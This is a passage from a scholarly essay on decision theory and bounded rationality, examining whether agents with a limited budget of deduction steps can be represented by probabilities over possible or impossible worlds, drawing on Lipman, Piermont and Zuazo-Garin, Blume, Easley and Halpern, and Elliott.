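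The model matches these values only because the bet on b pays $100 in a world where b is false. We could instead make b true in every a-world, but then the bet on c would have to pay more than $100 in some world. The bet on c is worth $50 to an agent told a, so it pays less than $100 in some a-world, which is now also a b-world. For the same bet to be worth $100 to an agent told b, it must pay more than $100 in another b-world.

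### Two conclusions from the same argument

The 1994 version of Lipman's theory can represent almost any preferences, including those of an agent with a step budget, but the logic of its worlds may differ from the agent's. In the table above, a is true in a world where b is not, so the representation implies that the agent does not infer b from a. The chain reasoner does infer b, as its bets on b show.

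Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, criticize the related approach of modelling limited agents as omniscient in a logic weaker than classical logic. Their counterexample is a program that generates proofs in classical propositional logic. Its reasoning is purely classical, and it misses theorems only because its computing power is limited. Describing it as a perfect reasoner in some other logic gives the wrong explanation of why it misses them. The same objection applies to the five worlds above if we read them as an account of how the chain reasoner thinks, but not if they are only meant to summarize its choices.

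If the payoffs must match the terms of the bets, no probability on any set of worlds represents the chain reasoner's choices. A model without a budget on deduction can represent the same preferences only because the act extension is allowed to change what the bets pay. This supports Lipman's warning, in his 1994 paper, that it would be premature to conclude from such a representation that the budget has no behavioural implications.

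The 1999 version, which also requires the worlds to match the equivalences the agent recognizes, excludes agents whose information ordering is not transitive. Lipman counts resource-bounded reasoners among them. He describes an agent who has time to deduce J from I, or K from J, but not K from I. He expects that I will rank at least as high as J, and J at least as high as K, but that I will not rank at least as high as K.

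This would extend the chain reasoner's failure of transitivity to the information ordering. But apart from recognized equivalence, the ordering depends on whether adding J to I changes the agent's preferences, not on what the agent deduces. An agent can deduce J from I and still benefit from being told J.

### When being told a conclusion helps

Lipman does not apply the definition to his example, so the check below is not his. It relies on the assumption that choices reveal beliefs, so adding a piece of information leaves the agent's preferences unchanged exactly when it leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

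When the chain reasoner is told a, it believes a and b. When it is told both a and b, it doesn't need to use its one step to infer b, so it infers c and takes the bet it would have refused if told only a. Adding b to a has changed a preference. The agent can't recognize a and b as equivalent, since they are not logically equivalent. So a does not rank at least as high as b, which means that the first of the two comparisons Lipman expects does not hold and the example doesn't violate transitivity.

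The chain reasoner meets the 1999 requirement, at least for information made up of a, b and c. The five worlds in the table match the equivalences it recognizes. If it is told a along with b, c or both, it comes to believe all three statements, and only the first world remains. If it is told a alone, it misses c, and the impossible world remains too. The worlds also reproduce its bets. So this model represents the simplest step-limited reasoner even by the stricter standard, although it still has to make the bet on b pay where b is false.

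The same holds for the ordering of any step-limited agent whose rules have one premise each, whatever the size of its budget. Such an agent's conclusions from a set of statements are the union of its conclusions from each statement separately. Adding J to I therefore changes nothing exactly when the agent's conclusions from J are already among its conclusions from I. This is again a relation of inclusion, so it is transitive. It also satisfies Lipman's other condition, which lets us compare information sets one statement at a time.

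A violation requires a rule that combines premises, and modus ponens is enough. Suppose the agent is now told the chain reasoner's two rules and can apply modus ponens for one step. Let J consist of a and "if a then b", and let I consist of J and "if b then c".

| The agent is told | It believes after one step, besides the conditionals | Choice between the bet on c and $60 |
|---|---|---|
| J | a, b | $60 |
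| J and b | a, b | $60 |
| I | a, b | $60 |
| I and b | a, b, c | The bet |

I ranks at least as high as J because it contains J. J ranks at least as high as b because adding b to J changes nothing. But I does not rank at least as high as b, because adding b to I lets the agent reach c. This violates transitivity, and here the act extension cannot fix this. If the worlds match the recognized equivalences, every I-world is a J-world and every J-world is a b-world. So once the agent has been told I, being told b rules out no further worlds and gives it no reason to change its choice.

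The example works for any fixed budget of n steps if the chain has n + 1 conditionals. I consists of the starting point and the whole chain, J is I without the last conditional, and b is the first intermediate conclusion. Being told b saves the agent one step, which it can use only if it has the last conditional.

Lipman's claim is therefore true of agents that use modus ponens with a fixed number of steps, and this seriously limits his theory. But his sketch does not establish the claim, because it also correctly describes the chain reasoner, whose ordering is transitive. The two agents make the same inferences about the number and differ only in whether the modeller treats the conditionals as built-in rules or as information.

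Transitivity can also fail for single statements. Take an agent with a budget of one step and the rules "from i infer j", "from i infer m", "from j infer m" and "from i and m infer z". If it is told i, it believes i, j and m, and telling it j as well adds nothing. If it is told j, it believes j and m, and telling it m as well adds nothing. But if it is told i and m, it also reaches z. So j is redundant given i, and m is redundant given j, but m is not redundant given i.

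A budget can also violate Lipman's condition of statement-by-statement comparison, which excludes agents who learn something from two facts together but nothing from either one alone. The agent with the rule "from x and y infer z" violates it. Once the agent is told i, adding x changes nothing because it infers x anyway, and the same is true of y. But if it is told both x and y, it can use its step to infer z. So i ranks at least as high as x or y alone, but not as high as the two together.

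Lipman treats this exclusion as separate from the one for resource-bounded reasoning, but both can have the same cause. If choices reveal beliefs, a rule-limited agent violates neither condition. For such an agent, J is redundant given I exactly when the agent infers every statement in J from I, and this relation is transitive by Cut. The assumption about choices matters, however. The agent with the seating rules for Anna and Ben needed two hints for a different reason. A single hint gave it a new belief that did not affect its choices.

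### Testing redundancy in every context

The ordering can fail to be transitive because it tests redundancy in only one context. Given J alone, b is redundant, but it no longer is when "if b then c" is added. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, use a stricter test. They also derive a subjective state space from preferences, but start from a single ranking of bets instead of a ranking for each information set. Each bet lists statements and pays a prize if at least one of them is true.

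An agent perceives that φ implies ψ if it is indifferent to adding φ to any list that already contains ψ. If φ cannot be true without ψ, someone who already wins whenever ψ is true gains nothing from also winning when φ is true. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that if the ranking of bets is reflexive and transitive, there is a set of worlds in which the φ-worlds lie inside the ψ-worlds exactly when the agent perceives that φ implies ψ. The result places no other restriction on the agent's logic.

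They need no separate condition that perceived implication is transitive, because this follows from the definition. Suppose that the chain reasoner perceives that a implies b and that b implies c, and that it is choosing among bets with the same prize:

1. It is indifferent between winning on c and winning on b or c, because b implies c.
2. It is indifferent between winning on b or c and winning on a, b or c, because a implies b.
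3. It is indifferent between winning on a, b or c and winning on a or c, because b implies c.

If the agent's indifference is transitive, it is also indifferent between winning on c and winning on a or c. The same three steps still work if any other statements are added to all the lists, so the agent perceives that a implies c.

A chain reasoner that pays extra to have *a* added to a bet on *c* therefore has either intransitive or transitive preferences. If they are intransitive, it is indifferent at each of the three steps but not between the first bet and the last. If they are transitive, it fails to see one of the two short implications on some list. It then does not count under the theory as perceiving that implication at all, even if it sees it on every shorter list.

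We could make Lipman's ordering transitive in the same way, by counting J as redundant given I only if it stays redundant whatever further information is added. But then b would no longer be redundant given a and "if a then b", although the agent infers b from them at once. Under the stricter test, an inference counts only if being told its conclusion would never help the agent. An agent with a budget may make few such inferences, since being told a conclusion usually saves it some work.

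### Worlds that obey the easy rules

Lipman's argument allows worlds that break even the simplest rules, such as the world where a is true and b is not. Many philosophers want to exclude such worlds because they want to model an agent that is limited but competent. David Lewis wrote in a letter to Graham Priest that he could reason about subtly impossible situations and rejected blatantly impossible ones, but did not understand how to distinguish the two.

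Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, counts an inconsistency as blatant if at most one application of a rule derives an explicit contradiction from it, and as subtle otherwise. By this standard, no complete world contains only subtle inconsistencies. He chose the rules to keep his proof short, but argues that in most other standard systems a few steps are enough to derive a contradiction from any impossible complete world.

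One of his examples of a subtle inconsistency consists of A, B, "if A, then if B then C" and "not C". Exposing it takes two applications of modus ponens. But a complete world that contains these four sentences must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation, and either one makes the inconsistency blatant, because a single application then exposes it. When the world contains "if B then C", applying modus ponens to that sentence and B yields C, which contradicts "not C". When it contains the negation, applying modus ponens to A and "if A, then if B then C" yields "if B then C", which contradicts the negation.

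Bjerring thinks incomplete worlds are the most promising way out. However, Bjerring and Skipper show that they do not help if each world must contain everything that follows from its truths within n easy steps. As in the earlier argument, a world closed under even one step is closed under any number of steps, because each conclusion is itself a truth in that world and the next step can start from it.

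For the chain reasoner, this requirement excludes the world where only a is true, because b is missing, and the world where only a and b are true, because c is missing. In every remaining world where a is true, b and c are also true, so the agent infers c from a after all.

These results and Lipman's argument rule out different models. Bjerring and Skipper's argument applies even to a single world, but only if that world has to obey the easy rules. Lipman's argument applies even when worlds can break any rule, provided the same set of worlds is used for everything the agent might be told. Giving the chain reasoner a new set of worlds for each piece of information avoids Lipman's problem, but its beliefs still aren't closed under its own rules, because it believes everything that follows in one step from what it was told but not always what follows in one more step.

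## Attempts to represent the step-limited reasoner after all

The argument that no set of worlds generates the chain reasoner's inferences assumes a fixed budget, certainty about each conclusion and a single set of worlds for everything the agent might hear. The version about choices also assumes that bets pay according to their terms. A modeller can give up any of these assumptions, or stop deriving degrees of belief from worlds. Economists and philosophers have developed several such theories for agents of limited ability, but the tests on the chain reasoner below are not theirs.

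In the number game, a means that the number drawn is a multiple of 8, b that it is a multiple of 4, and c that it is even. If the chain reasoner hears only a, it values a $100 bet on b at $100 and a $100 bet on c at $50. If it hears b, with or without a, it values the bet on c at $100. A successful representation has to reproduce all of these values.

### A budget that survives chaining

Lipman notes that inference in polynomial time is transitive. Suppose an agent needs n² operations to infer a conclusion B from premises of length n. It writes at most one symbol per operation, so B is at most n² symbols long. If inferring C from B takes a number of operations equal to the cube of B's length, the second inference takes at most (n²)³ = n⁶ operations. The total is at most n² + n⁶, which is still polynomial in n.

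This works only because the exponent has no upper limit. If the budget is n² and each of two stretches takes the square of its starting length, the second may take n⁴ operations. The agent can then complete each stretch on its own but not both in a row, like the chain reasoner. To make inference transitive, the modeller has to allow every exponent, which makes the bound very loose. It permits n⁶ operations, for example, which for n = 1,000 would take about 32 years on a machine that performs a billion per second.

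The polynomial-time agent also infers c from a, since a chain of n simple conditionals takes only about n rounds. Any other transitive limit that allows every single link also allows every finite chain. So this approach represents an agent that has no difficulty with chains, rather than the chain reasoner.

### Being nearly sure

The argument about choices depends on certainty, as the case of the penguins showed. To put numbers on that case, suppose that a fifth of the animals in a collection are birds, one animal in a hundred is a penguin, and penguins are the only birds there that cannot fly. Let a mean that an animal drawn at random is a penguin, b that it is a bird, and c that it can fly. Then:

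- P(b given a) = 1
- P(c given b) = 0.19/0.20 = 0.95
- P(c given a) = 0

An agent that accepts whatever is at least 95% likely therefore accepts b when it hears a, and c when it hears b, but rejects c when it hears a, even in a model without impossible worlds.

The example works because penguins are rare among birds. Every a-world without c is either an a-world without b or a b-world without c, so

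P(not c given a) ≤ P(not b given a) + P(not c given b) × P(b)/P(a).

For the penguins, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the agent can be sure that c is false. In the number game, b is only twice as likely as a. If the agent hears a and is sure of b but gives c a probability of 0.5, it must give "not c" a probability of at least 0.25 when it hears b. The bet on c is then worth at most $75, but the chain reasoner values it at $100.

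Making a rarer would remove this difficulty, but there is a better test. Tell the agent both a and b. Someone who already knows that the animal is a penguin learns nothing from hearing that it is a bird and still expects it not to fly. The chain reasoner, however, becomes sure of c, because hearing b saves it a step. No probability on worlds can come close to this pattern, since

P(c given a) ≥ P(b given a) × P(c given a and b).

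If an agent is 95% sure of b given a, and 95% sure of c given both a and b, it must be at least 90% sure of c given a alone. So although high probability does not preserve transitivity, over a few steps it nearly preserves Cut, the property that step limits violate. The penguin model only imitates limited deduction, since the agent it describes knows about an exception.

Small doubts can add up over a longer chain. Consider an agent that is never more than 95% sure of a step and accepts only conclusions that are at least 90% likely. It may accept the second conclusion in a chain, at 0.95² ≈ 0.90, but not the third, at 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. It then resembles an agent that can take only two steps, and hearing the first conclusion helps it. This is a reasonable model of someone who expects to make mistakes when adding up a long column of figures. But that person is limited by unreliability rather than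 time, and unreliability lowers confidence even in the first step. On hearing a, the chain reasoner would pay $99.99 for the bet on b, while the doubtful agent would pay about $95. The model also doesn't represent further thinking, unlike logical induction, a method that revises probabilities for mathematical statements as computation continues.

### Programs as the objects of choice

Savage's agent ranks functions, regardless of how they are described. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) let the agent rank the descriptions themselves, written as simple programs. The basic programs are primitive choices such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". If t is a test (a statement that may be true or false) and x and y are programs, then "if t then x else y" is also a program. States and outcomes are part of the representation, along with the probability and the utility function,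 rather than specified in advance by the modeller.

This approach is well suited to framing effects. McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read survival figures for both treatments, such as that 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years. The other group read the equivalent death figures, such as that 10 die in the post-operative period and 66 are dead after five years. Only 18% of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the second. Blume and colleagues treat "90 live" and "10 die" as separate tests, which an agent need not recognize as equivalent.

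Their main condition on preferences is a *cancellation axiom*. Take two lists of programs of the same length, and suppose that in every possible case both lists lead to the same primitive choices, counting repetitions but ignoring order. The axiom then forbids the agent to rank every program in one list at least as high as its counterpart in the other and one of them strictly higher. For example, these two lists match whether or not it rains:

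| | If it rains | If it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| First list: always take the umbrella | Umbrella | Umbrella |
| First list: always take the hat | Hat | Hat |
| Second list: if it rains then take the umbrella, else the hat | Umbrella | Hat |
| Second list: if it rains then take the hat, else the umbrella | Hat | Umbrella |

Suppose an agent ranks "always take the umbrella" above "if it rains then take the umbrella, else the hat". These programs differ only on dry days, so the agent prefers the umbrella on those days. "If it rains then take the hat, else the umbrella" and "always take the hat" also differ only on dry days, so by the axiom the agent must rank the first at least as high as the second.

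Cancellation implies that preferences are transitive and satisfy a form of the sure-thing principle. Blume and colleagues prove that, for complete rankings, cancellation is necessary and sufficient for an expected-utility representation. They warn that the choice of outcomes needs some justification from outside the theory, since the theorem lets the modeller construct them.

How much logic the agent must know depends on what counts as a possible case. In the basic version, each case is a consistent assignment of true or false to every primitive test, so the agent must be indifferent between programs whose tests are logically equivalent. For example, one program might pay if "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is true, and another if "not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))" is true. These conditions are equivalent, but few people would notice at a glance.

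To allow for people who aren't logically omniscient, Blume and colleagues choose a finite set of tests that programs may use, and let each case assign "true" or "false" to every test without obeying logic. A case can, for example, assign "true" to both a test and its negation. The proofs carry over almost unchanged, and Blume and colleagues conclude that their representation theorems apply "even to resource-bounded reasoners".

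To check this claim on the chain reasoner, let the tests be a, b and c, and write the bet on c as "if c then $100 else $0". There are eight assignments of truth values, and a is true in four of them:

| b | c | The bet on c pays | Does the agent disregard this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $100 | No |
| True | False | $0 | Yes, because it is sure of c given b |
| False | True | $100 | Yes, because it is sure of b given a |
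| False | False | $0 | Yes, because it is sure of b given a |

The bet pays $100 in the only case that matters, so the agent must value it at $100 given a, not at $50. The theorem therefore excludes the chain reasoner. Arbitrary truth assignments are impossible worlds, so the argument from inclusion applies to them too. Adding more tests does not help, because even if we gave "a and b" a truth value independent of the values of a and b, every assignment would still make b true or false and c true or false.

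Blume and colleagues also allow incomplete preferences, and they list lack of time and the computation required among the reasons an agent may be unable to compare two options. They represent such an agent with a set of probabilities or a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers one program to another only if it ranks higher under every member of the set. This does not help the chain reasoner either. If the agent is sure of b given a and of c given b, then every probability in the set makes c certain given a.

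The first of two ways to fit the chain reasoner into the framework is to make the bets primitive choices, such as buying a ticket marked B or C, instead of programs that mention b or c. Cancellation then does not connect the tickets to the tests, so the five-world model of the chain reasoner's bets works again, but it still does not show what the agent infers.

The other way is to question how the framework treats information. It starts from one ranking of programs and defines the agent as preferring x to y conditional on t if the agent ranks "if t then x else z" above "if t then y else z". But an agent that compares two programs beginning with "if b" has not heard b, and might not use its only step to work out what follows from b. Its ranking of programs could then satisfy cancellation even though its choices after hearing b differ from those the ranking predicts. The theorem would represent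 its plans but not how it processes information. Lipman avoids this problem by starting with a separate ranking for each information set.

The claim about resource-bounded reasoners is correct for agents whose limits consist in failing to recognize equivalences, however hard those equivalences are to see. Blume and colleagues suggest a way to measure this failure. If the modeller regards two tests as equivalent, the probability of the states where their truth values differ measures how far the agent is from agreeing. They also count the restriction to finitely many tests as a model of limited resources, because an agent may be unable to carry out some long sequences of tests. But neither idea represents deduction that stops after a certain number of steps.

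### Describing effects in words

A program in this framework describes when to act, but its primitive choices have no internal structure. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes the effects of actions in the same language as the tests. The action do(φ) makes φ true. For example, a government can raise the minimum wage to $15. That description leaves open whether businesses will close or jobs will disappear, so the agent has to fill in the rest. The model represents this with a *selection function*, which picks the closest state to each state in which φ is true. Bjorndahl and Halpern construct the states, the selection function, the probability and the utility function from the agent's preferences.

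Two people with the same beliefs and values can therefore disagree about a policy because they fill in its side effects differently. A selection function cannot represent missed deductions in the same way, because it cannot leave out any logical consequences of φ. Every state in the model obeys classical logic, so in any state where φ is true, everything that follows from φ is also true.

The preferences have to respect logic too. Under one axiom, if φ is equivalent to a disjunction of more specific statements, then in any fully described situation doing φ is as good as doing one of them. The axiom doesn't rule out a disjunction with only one member, and in that case it makes the agent indifferent between do(φ) and do(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are logically equivalent.

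Bjorndahl and Halpern say that an agent in their framework could react differently to "every citizen is paid at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner pays at least $15 an hour", even if we can see that the two are equivalent. This is possible if the language treats them as unrelated primitive statements. But the framework cannot represent an agent who understands the primitive statements but can't follow a long formula built from them.

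Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, add plans with several stages, such as walking to a café and then calling a friend if it is open. They state that their cancellation axiom prevents agents from distinguishing logically equivalent formulas. A plan's depth is the number of actions in its sequence, and the agent's deductions use no resources, however deep the plan is. A modeller could replace the classical states with arbitrary truth assignments, as Blume and colleagues do, but the table above would then apply again.

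The survey *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) covers another approach, in which a player's utility in a game depends directly on the language used to describe the situation. This can explain why someone reacts differently to two descriptions of the same result. The chain reasoner's problem is different because the reasoner values $100 the same way throughout but does not know whether it will get the money.

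### Degrees of belief without worlds

Each of these theories derives degrees of belief from a probability on a set of worlds. The philosopher Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, gives up this requirement. He wants a theorem for ordinary people, who miss logical consequences and whose degrees of belief, or *credences*, may violate the laws of probability. His agent ranks outcomes and simple gambles. The gamble [o₁, P; o₂] yields o₁ if P is true and o₂ if P is false. Following a method of Frank Ramsey's, the theorem finds the agent's credences in three stages:

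1. It identifies propositions with a credence of one half. If an agent prefers o₁ to o₂ but does not care which of them it gets if P is true and which if P is false, its credence in P is one half.
2. It uses gambles on these propositions to compare differences in utility. If π has a credence of one half and the agent is indifferent between [o₁, π; o₄] and [o₂, π; o₃], the difference in utility between o₁ and o₂ equals the difference between o₃ and o₄.
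3. It calculates the credence in any other proposition from the value of a gamble on it:

Cr(P) = (U([o₁, P; o₂]) − U(o₂)) / (U(o₁) − U(o₂)).

If o₁ has utility 1, o₂ has utility 0 and the gamble has utility 0.75, the credence in P is 0.75.

None of these stages compares P with what follows from it. In one of Elliott's examples, an agent has a credence of 0.75 in P but only 0.25 in "P or Q". An agent might even have a credence of 0.5 in "P or not P". But the theorem does require credences in P and "not P" to add up to 1.

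The conditions on preferences are less permissive. The agent must have a complete ranking of the relevant outcomes and gambles, and it must be neutral towards risk. Its credence in P must also be the same whatever prizes the gamble offers. Savage's guesser, who thinks harder for a dollar than for a penny, violates this last condition. With a penny at stake she might give "8,051 is prime" a credence of one half, but with more at stake she would do the division and lower it to 0. Elliott regards the condition as rather strong and considers representations without it. His theorem covers only simple gambles, so it leaves open how the agent ranks more complicated options.

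The formula for credences lets us give the chain reasoner a credence of 1 in "if a then b" and in "if b then c", and a credence of 0.5 in "if a then c". But it would equally allow 1, 1 and 0, or 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, because the credence in a proposition restricts only the credence in its negation. So we learn nothing about how the agent reasons from the fact that these numbers fit.

Elliott restores some logic with a relation between propositions, which he prefers to read as "the agent believes that P implies Q". An agent who believes that two propositions imply each other must give them the same credence and value gambles on them equally. Elliott also assumes that an agent who believes that P implies Q treats P and "P and Q" as equivalent.

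Elliott does not want to assume that believed implication is transitive, but he does assume that if an agent believes P and Q are equivalent, it believes that whatever implies P also implies Q. He points out that this leads to transitivity if an agent who believes that P implies "Q and R" also believes that P implies Q. The chain reasoner believes that b is equivalent to "b and c". It also believes that a implies b, so it must believe that a implies "b and c", and therefore that a implies c. Elliott considers the assumption about equivalence the most problematic of its group and describes ways to do without it.

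Even without it, the chain reasoner causes trouble, because equality of credences is itself transitive. The agent can recognize each of these equivalences with its single step:

1. a is equivalent to "a and b", because b follows from a.
2. "a and b" is equivalent to "a and b and c", because c follows from b.
3. "a and b and c" is equivalent to "a and c", because b follows from a.

Recognized equivalents have equal credences, so the agent must have the same credence in a as in "a and c". In the number game, it must therefore pay the same for a bet that the number is a multiple of 8 as for a bet that it is an even multiple of 8. But someone who does not see that multiples of 8 are even would pay less for the second bet. If they give c a probability of one half when they suppose a, they would pay $12.50 for a $100 bet on a and $6.25 for the same bet on "a and c".

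To keep this agent in the theory, we would have to deny that it really believes one of the three equivalences, although it recognizes each one as soon as it considers it. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's definition of perceived implication has a similar result. Elliott's theorem therefore represents the chain reasoner only if the relation of believed implication leaves out some of the agent's one-step inferences.

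### Restricting what acts pay at impossible worlds

Dominance is one candidate for the natural restriction that Lipman wanted on his act extension h. It requires that if one act has an outcome at least as good as another's in every consistent state, it also does at every impossible world. The averaging rule for the dinner example and the cautious rule for Ellsberg's urn both satisfy dominance.

Dominance rules out the chain reasoner. Every multiple of 4 is even, so the bet on c pays at least as much as the bet on b in every consistent state. With dominance, the bet on c also pays at least as much at every impossible world, so it can't be worth less than the bet on b, whatever the agent hears. But when the chain reasoner hears a, it values the bet on b at $100 and the bet on c at $50.

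This restriction excludes far more than budget-limited agents. A rule-limited agent that has never learned that multiples of 4 are even also violates dominance, because when it hears b, it too values the bet on b above the bet on c. The agent in the dinner example satisfies dominance because it misjudges only what its information implies about Anna, not how the bets are related. Dominance therefore allows some logical mistakes about information but none about which bet pays at least as much as another.

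Lipman's other suggestion is to define acts as functions from statements to consequences. This solves the problem of the box on the blackboard. Applied naturally to the number game, it makes the bet on c pay $100 wherever c is true and nothing elsewhere. But then every bet pays according to its terms, and no probability on a single set of worlds can represent the chain reasoner's choices.

### Separating what is true from what the agent has heard

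The remaining assumption is that hearing b leaves the agent with exactly the worlds where b is true. The chain reasoner treats b differently when it has heard b than when it had to infer b, because inferring b uses up its step. A model can represent this difference if each world specifies both which statements are true and what the agent has heard.

| The agent has heard | In the worlds that remain | Value of the bet on c |
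|---|---|---|
| a | a and b are always true, and c is true with probability 0.5 | $50 |
| b | b and c are always true | $100 |
| a and b | a, b and c are always true | $100 |

This is an ordinary probability, and every bet pays according to its terms. Some worlds are still impossible, since a and b are true in them and c is not. Transitivity causes no trouble because an agent that hears a is sure of b but knows that it has not heard b, so it does not end up in the worlds where c is guaranteed.

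This model reproduces all the chain reasoner's choices in the number game, but the same method would reproduce almost any other choices. Each thing the agent might hear has its own group of worlds, unconnected to the others. A modeller could just as easily describe an agent that infers c from a and gives up c on hearing b. Even if we know how the chain reasoner bets after hearing a and after hearing b, we cannot predict from the model alone how it will bet after hearing both.

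To make predictions, the modeller has to add a rule that connects the groups. The additive law is one such rule, but it uses numbers of steps, which neither the worlds nor the probabilities contain. The modeller has to get these numbers from a theory of how the agent deduces, or from evidence about how its choices change when it has more time.

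## What behaviour can reveal about limits on reasoning

An agent's choices *identify* a feature of its reasoning if every model that fits the choices agrees on that feature. In Savage's theory, if a consequence is worth the same in every state, choices identify the agent's probabilities, and its utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Choices identify much less about an agent's deductions, even if an observer could see every choice the agent would ever make.

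### Worlds that the choices leave open

Lipman proves that every agent whose preferences meet his conditions has a subjective state space, but the agent usually has several. For example, a language might contain only the statements "it is raining", "it is not raining" and "it is raining or it is not". An agent might infer the third statement from either of the others but not see that it is trivially true, so its preferences would change when it heard that statement alone.

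| World | Statements true there | Does the model need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | "Raining", "raining or not" | Yes |
| No rain | "Not raining", "raining or not" | Yes |
| Blank | None | Yes |
| Trivial | "Raining or not" | Optional |
| Contradictory | All three | Optional |

Without the blank world, "raining or not" would be true in every world, so hearing it could not change anything. The modeller can include one, both or neither of the two optional worlds, so four state spaces match the equivalences this agent recognizes. The agent's choices therefore don't show whether it thinks it might be both raining and not raining. No information set contains both "raining" and "not raining", so the agent never hears anything that would leave only the contradictory world.

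In an appendix to his 1999 paper, Lipman determines exactly how much freedom the modeller has. A set of worlds that includes the consistent states matches the recognized equivalences if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Every world respects the agent's inferences. If an information set is true at a world, so is everything the agent infers from it.
- There are enough worlds to show what the agent does not infer. For each information set, some group of worlds has in common exactly the statements that the agent infers from it.

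The trivial world is optional because the rain and no-rain worlds already share only the statement "raining or not". The modeller can also choose whether contradictions are true at the added worlds, since no information set contains one.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin derive a state space from bets and face the same problem. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) notes that the state space in the 2020 version of their paper is not unique. In the January 2026 version, they prove that the agent's perceived implications only narrow the state space to a range between a smallest and a largest candidate.

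Choices reveal even less about the probabilities of these worlds. If the language contains a contradiction, Lipman's proof gives every agent the same utility function, u(x) = x, and makes all the worlds equally likely. A cautious investor and a keen gambler can thus have the same utilities and probabilities in the model and differ only in their act extensions, which specify what acts yield at impossible worlds.

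All of an agent's state spaces share its information ordering, but that ordering can leave out some of the agent's inferences, as the chain reasoner showed.

### Faulty logic or faulty probability

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) told subjects about a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The subjects then ranked several statements about her by likelihood, and 85% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" below "Linda is active in the feminist movement" but above "Linda is a bank teller". But whenever the first of these statements is true, the last is true too, so the last can't be less likely.

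In the earlier version of their paper, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin use an agent with this ranking to show that one mistake can have two explanations. The agent assigns a likelihood of 3/4 to "feminist", 1/2 to "teller and feminist" and 1/4 to "teller". Two models fit these numbers, one with the four consistent states and the other with four equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 4.

| Statement | Likelihood | Where it is true with correct logic | Where it is true with faulty logic |
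|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 3/4 | Both, feminist only | 1, 2, 3 |
| Teller and feminist | 1/2 | Both | 1, 2 |
| Teller | 1/4 | Both, teller only | 4 |

In the model with correct logic, the likelihoods are not a probability, because the two states where Linda is a teller get a lower number together than one of them gets alone. In the model with faulty logic, the likelihoods are an ordinary probability, but at worlds 1 and 2 "teller and feminist" is true and "teller" is not. The bets are the same in both models, so we can't tell from them whether the agent misunderstands "and" or misjudges probabilities.

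Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that this duality is general. Their agent ranks bets that pay one unit of utility if a statement is true, and also lotteries over such bets, whose known odds it handles correctly. The more logic the agent's ranking respects, the closer both kinds of model come to the standard one:

| What the ranking respects | Faulty logic with an ordinary probability | Correct logic with faulty likelihoods |
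|---|---|---|
| Only the known odds | Statements can be true at any worlds | No model fits every such agent |
| Logical equivalence | Equivalent statements are true at the same worlds | Any likelihoods |
| Logical implication | A statement's consequences are true wherever it is | A larger set of states is never less likely |
| An inequality for several statements with a common consequence | "A and B" is true exactly where A and B both are | Belief functions |
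| Additivity for incompatible statements | Correct logic | An ordinary probability |

Belief functions are likelihoods that can assign a set of states more than the sum of what they assign its members. The agent with Ellsberg's urn has a belief function that assigns 2/3 to "black or yellow" but only 1/6 each to "black" and "yellow".

In the case in the first row of the table, an observer can tell faulty logic from faulty probability. If an agent values bets on two logically equivalent statements differently, no likelihoods on consistent states, however odd, can represent this behaviour, because both bets win in the same states. The Linda case doesn't allow this distinction, because it shows a failure to respect implication, which either kind of model can explain.

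Different models of the same agent can differ on which implications it grasps, so Piermont and Zuazo-Garin needed a definition that depends only on the agent's bets. Under their earlier, more lenient version, an agent understands that φ implies ψ if at least one model with an ordinary probability makes ψ true wherever φ is. They prove that this happens exactly when the agent is at least as willing to bet on ψ as on φ. The chain reasoner meets this condition before hearing anything, because it values a $100 bet that the number is even at $50 and a $100 bet that it is a multiple of 8 at $12.50. It therefore counts as understanding that a multiple of 8 is even, although it cannot make that inference.

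The later definition is stricter. It requires the agent to be indifferent to adding φ to any list of winning conditions that contains ψ. Someone who would pay extra to win on "multiple of 8" as well as on "even" doesn't perceive that the first implies the second, even though they know that even numbers are more common than multiples of 8.

This stricter test also helps to choose between explanations of the Linda experiment. People may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a teller and not a feminist, just as "these are my friends Ani and John, John is from Australia" suggests that Ani is not from Australia. Or they may take "and" to mean "either", as in "he invited friends and colleagues". Someone who takes "teller" to exclude feminists would pay to add "teller" to a bet on "teller and feminist". Someone who takes "and" to mean "either" would pay nothing to add it, because they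 think "teller" implies "teller and feminist".

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin present both readings as consistent with the experiment. But with an ordinary probability, taking "and" to mean "either" explains only half of the ranking. "Feminist" would also imply "teller and feminist", so it could not be more likely, yet 85% of the subjects ranked it higher.

Another way to separate the two kinds of error is to remove the uncertainty from a problem and keep the arithmetic. Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa did this in 2019 with a problem like this one. A firm is worth either $20 or $120 to its owner, with equal probability, and half as much again to the buyer. The buyer names a price, and the owner sells if it is at least the firm's value to the owner. Offering $20 yields an expected profit of $5, while offering $120 yields an expected loss of $15, because the buyer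 might pay $120 for a firm worth only $30 to them. In the version without uncertainty, there are two firms, one of each value, and the same offer goes to both owners. The buyer now makes $10 by offering $20 and loses $30 by offering $120. Both amounts are double those in the first version, so $20 is still the better offer, but people made more mistakes when the value was uncertain.

The duality offers an explanation of this result, since removing uncertainty rules out errors of probability, and many errors of logic are equivalent to those. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's earlier version draws the extreme conclusion that an agent who respects logical equivalence should make no such mistakes once nothing is uncertain. The condition about equivalence is essential, because people who haven't computed the 10,000th digit of √2 still make mistakes about the box, even though nothing about the digit is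 uncertain.

### A missed inference or a different theory

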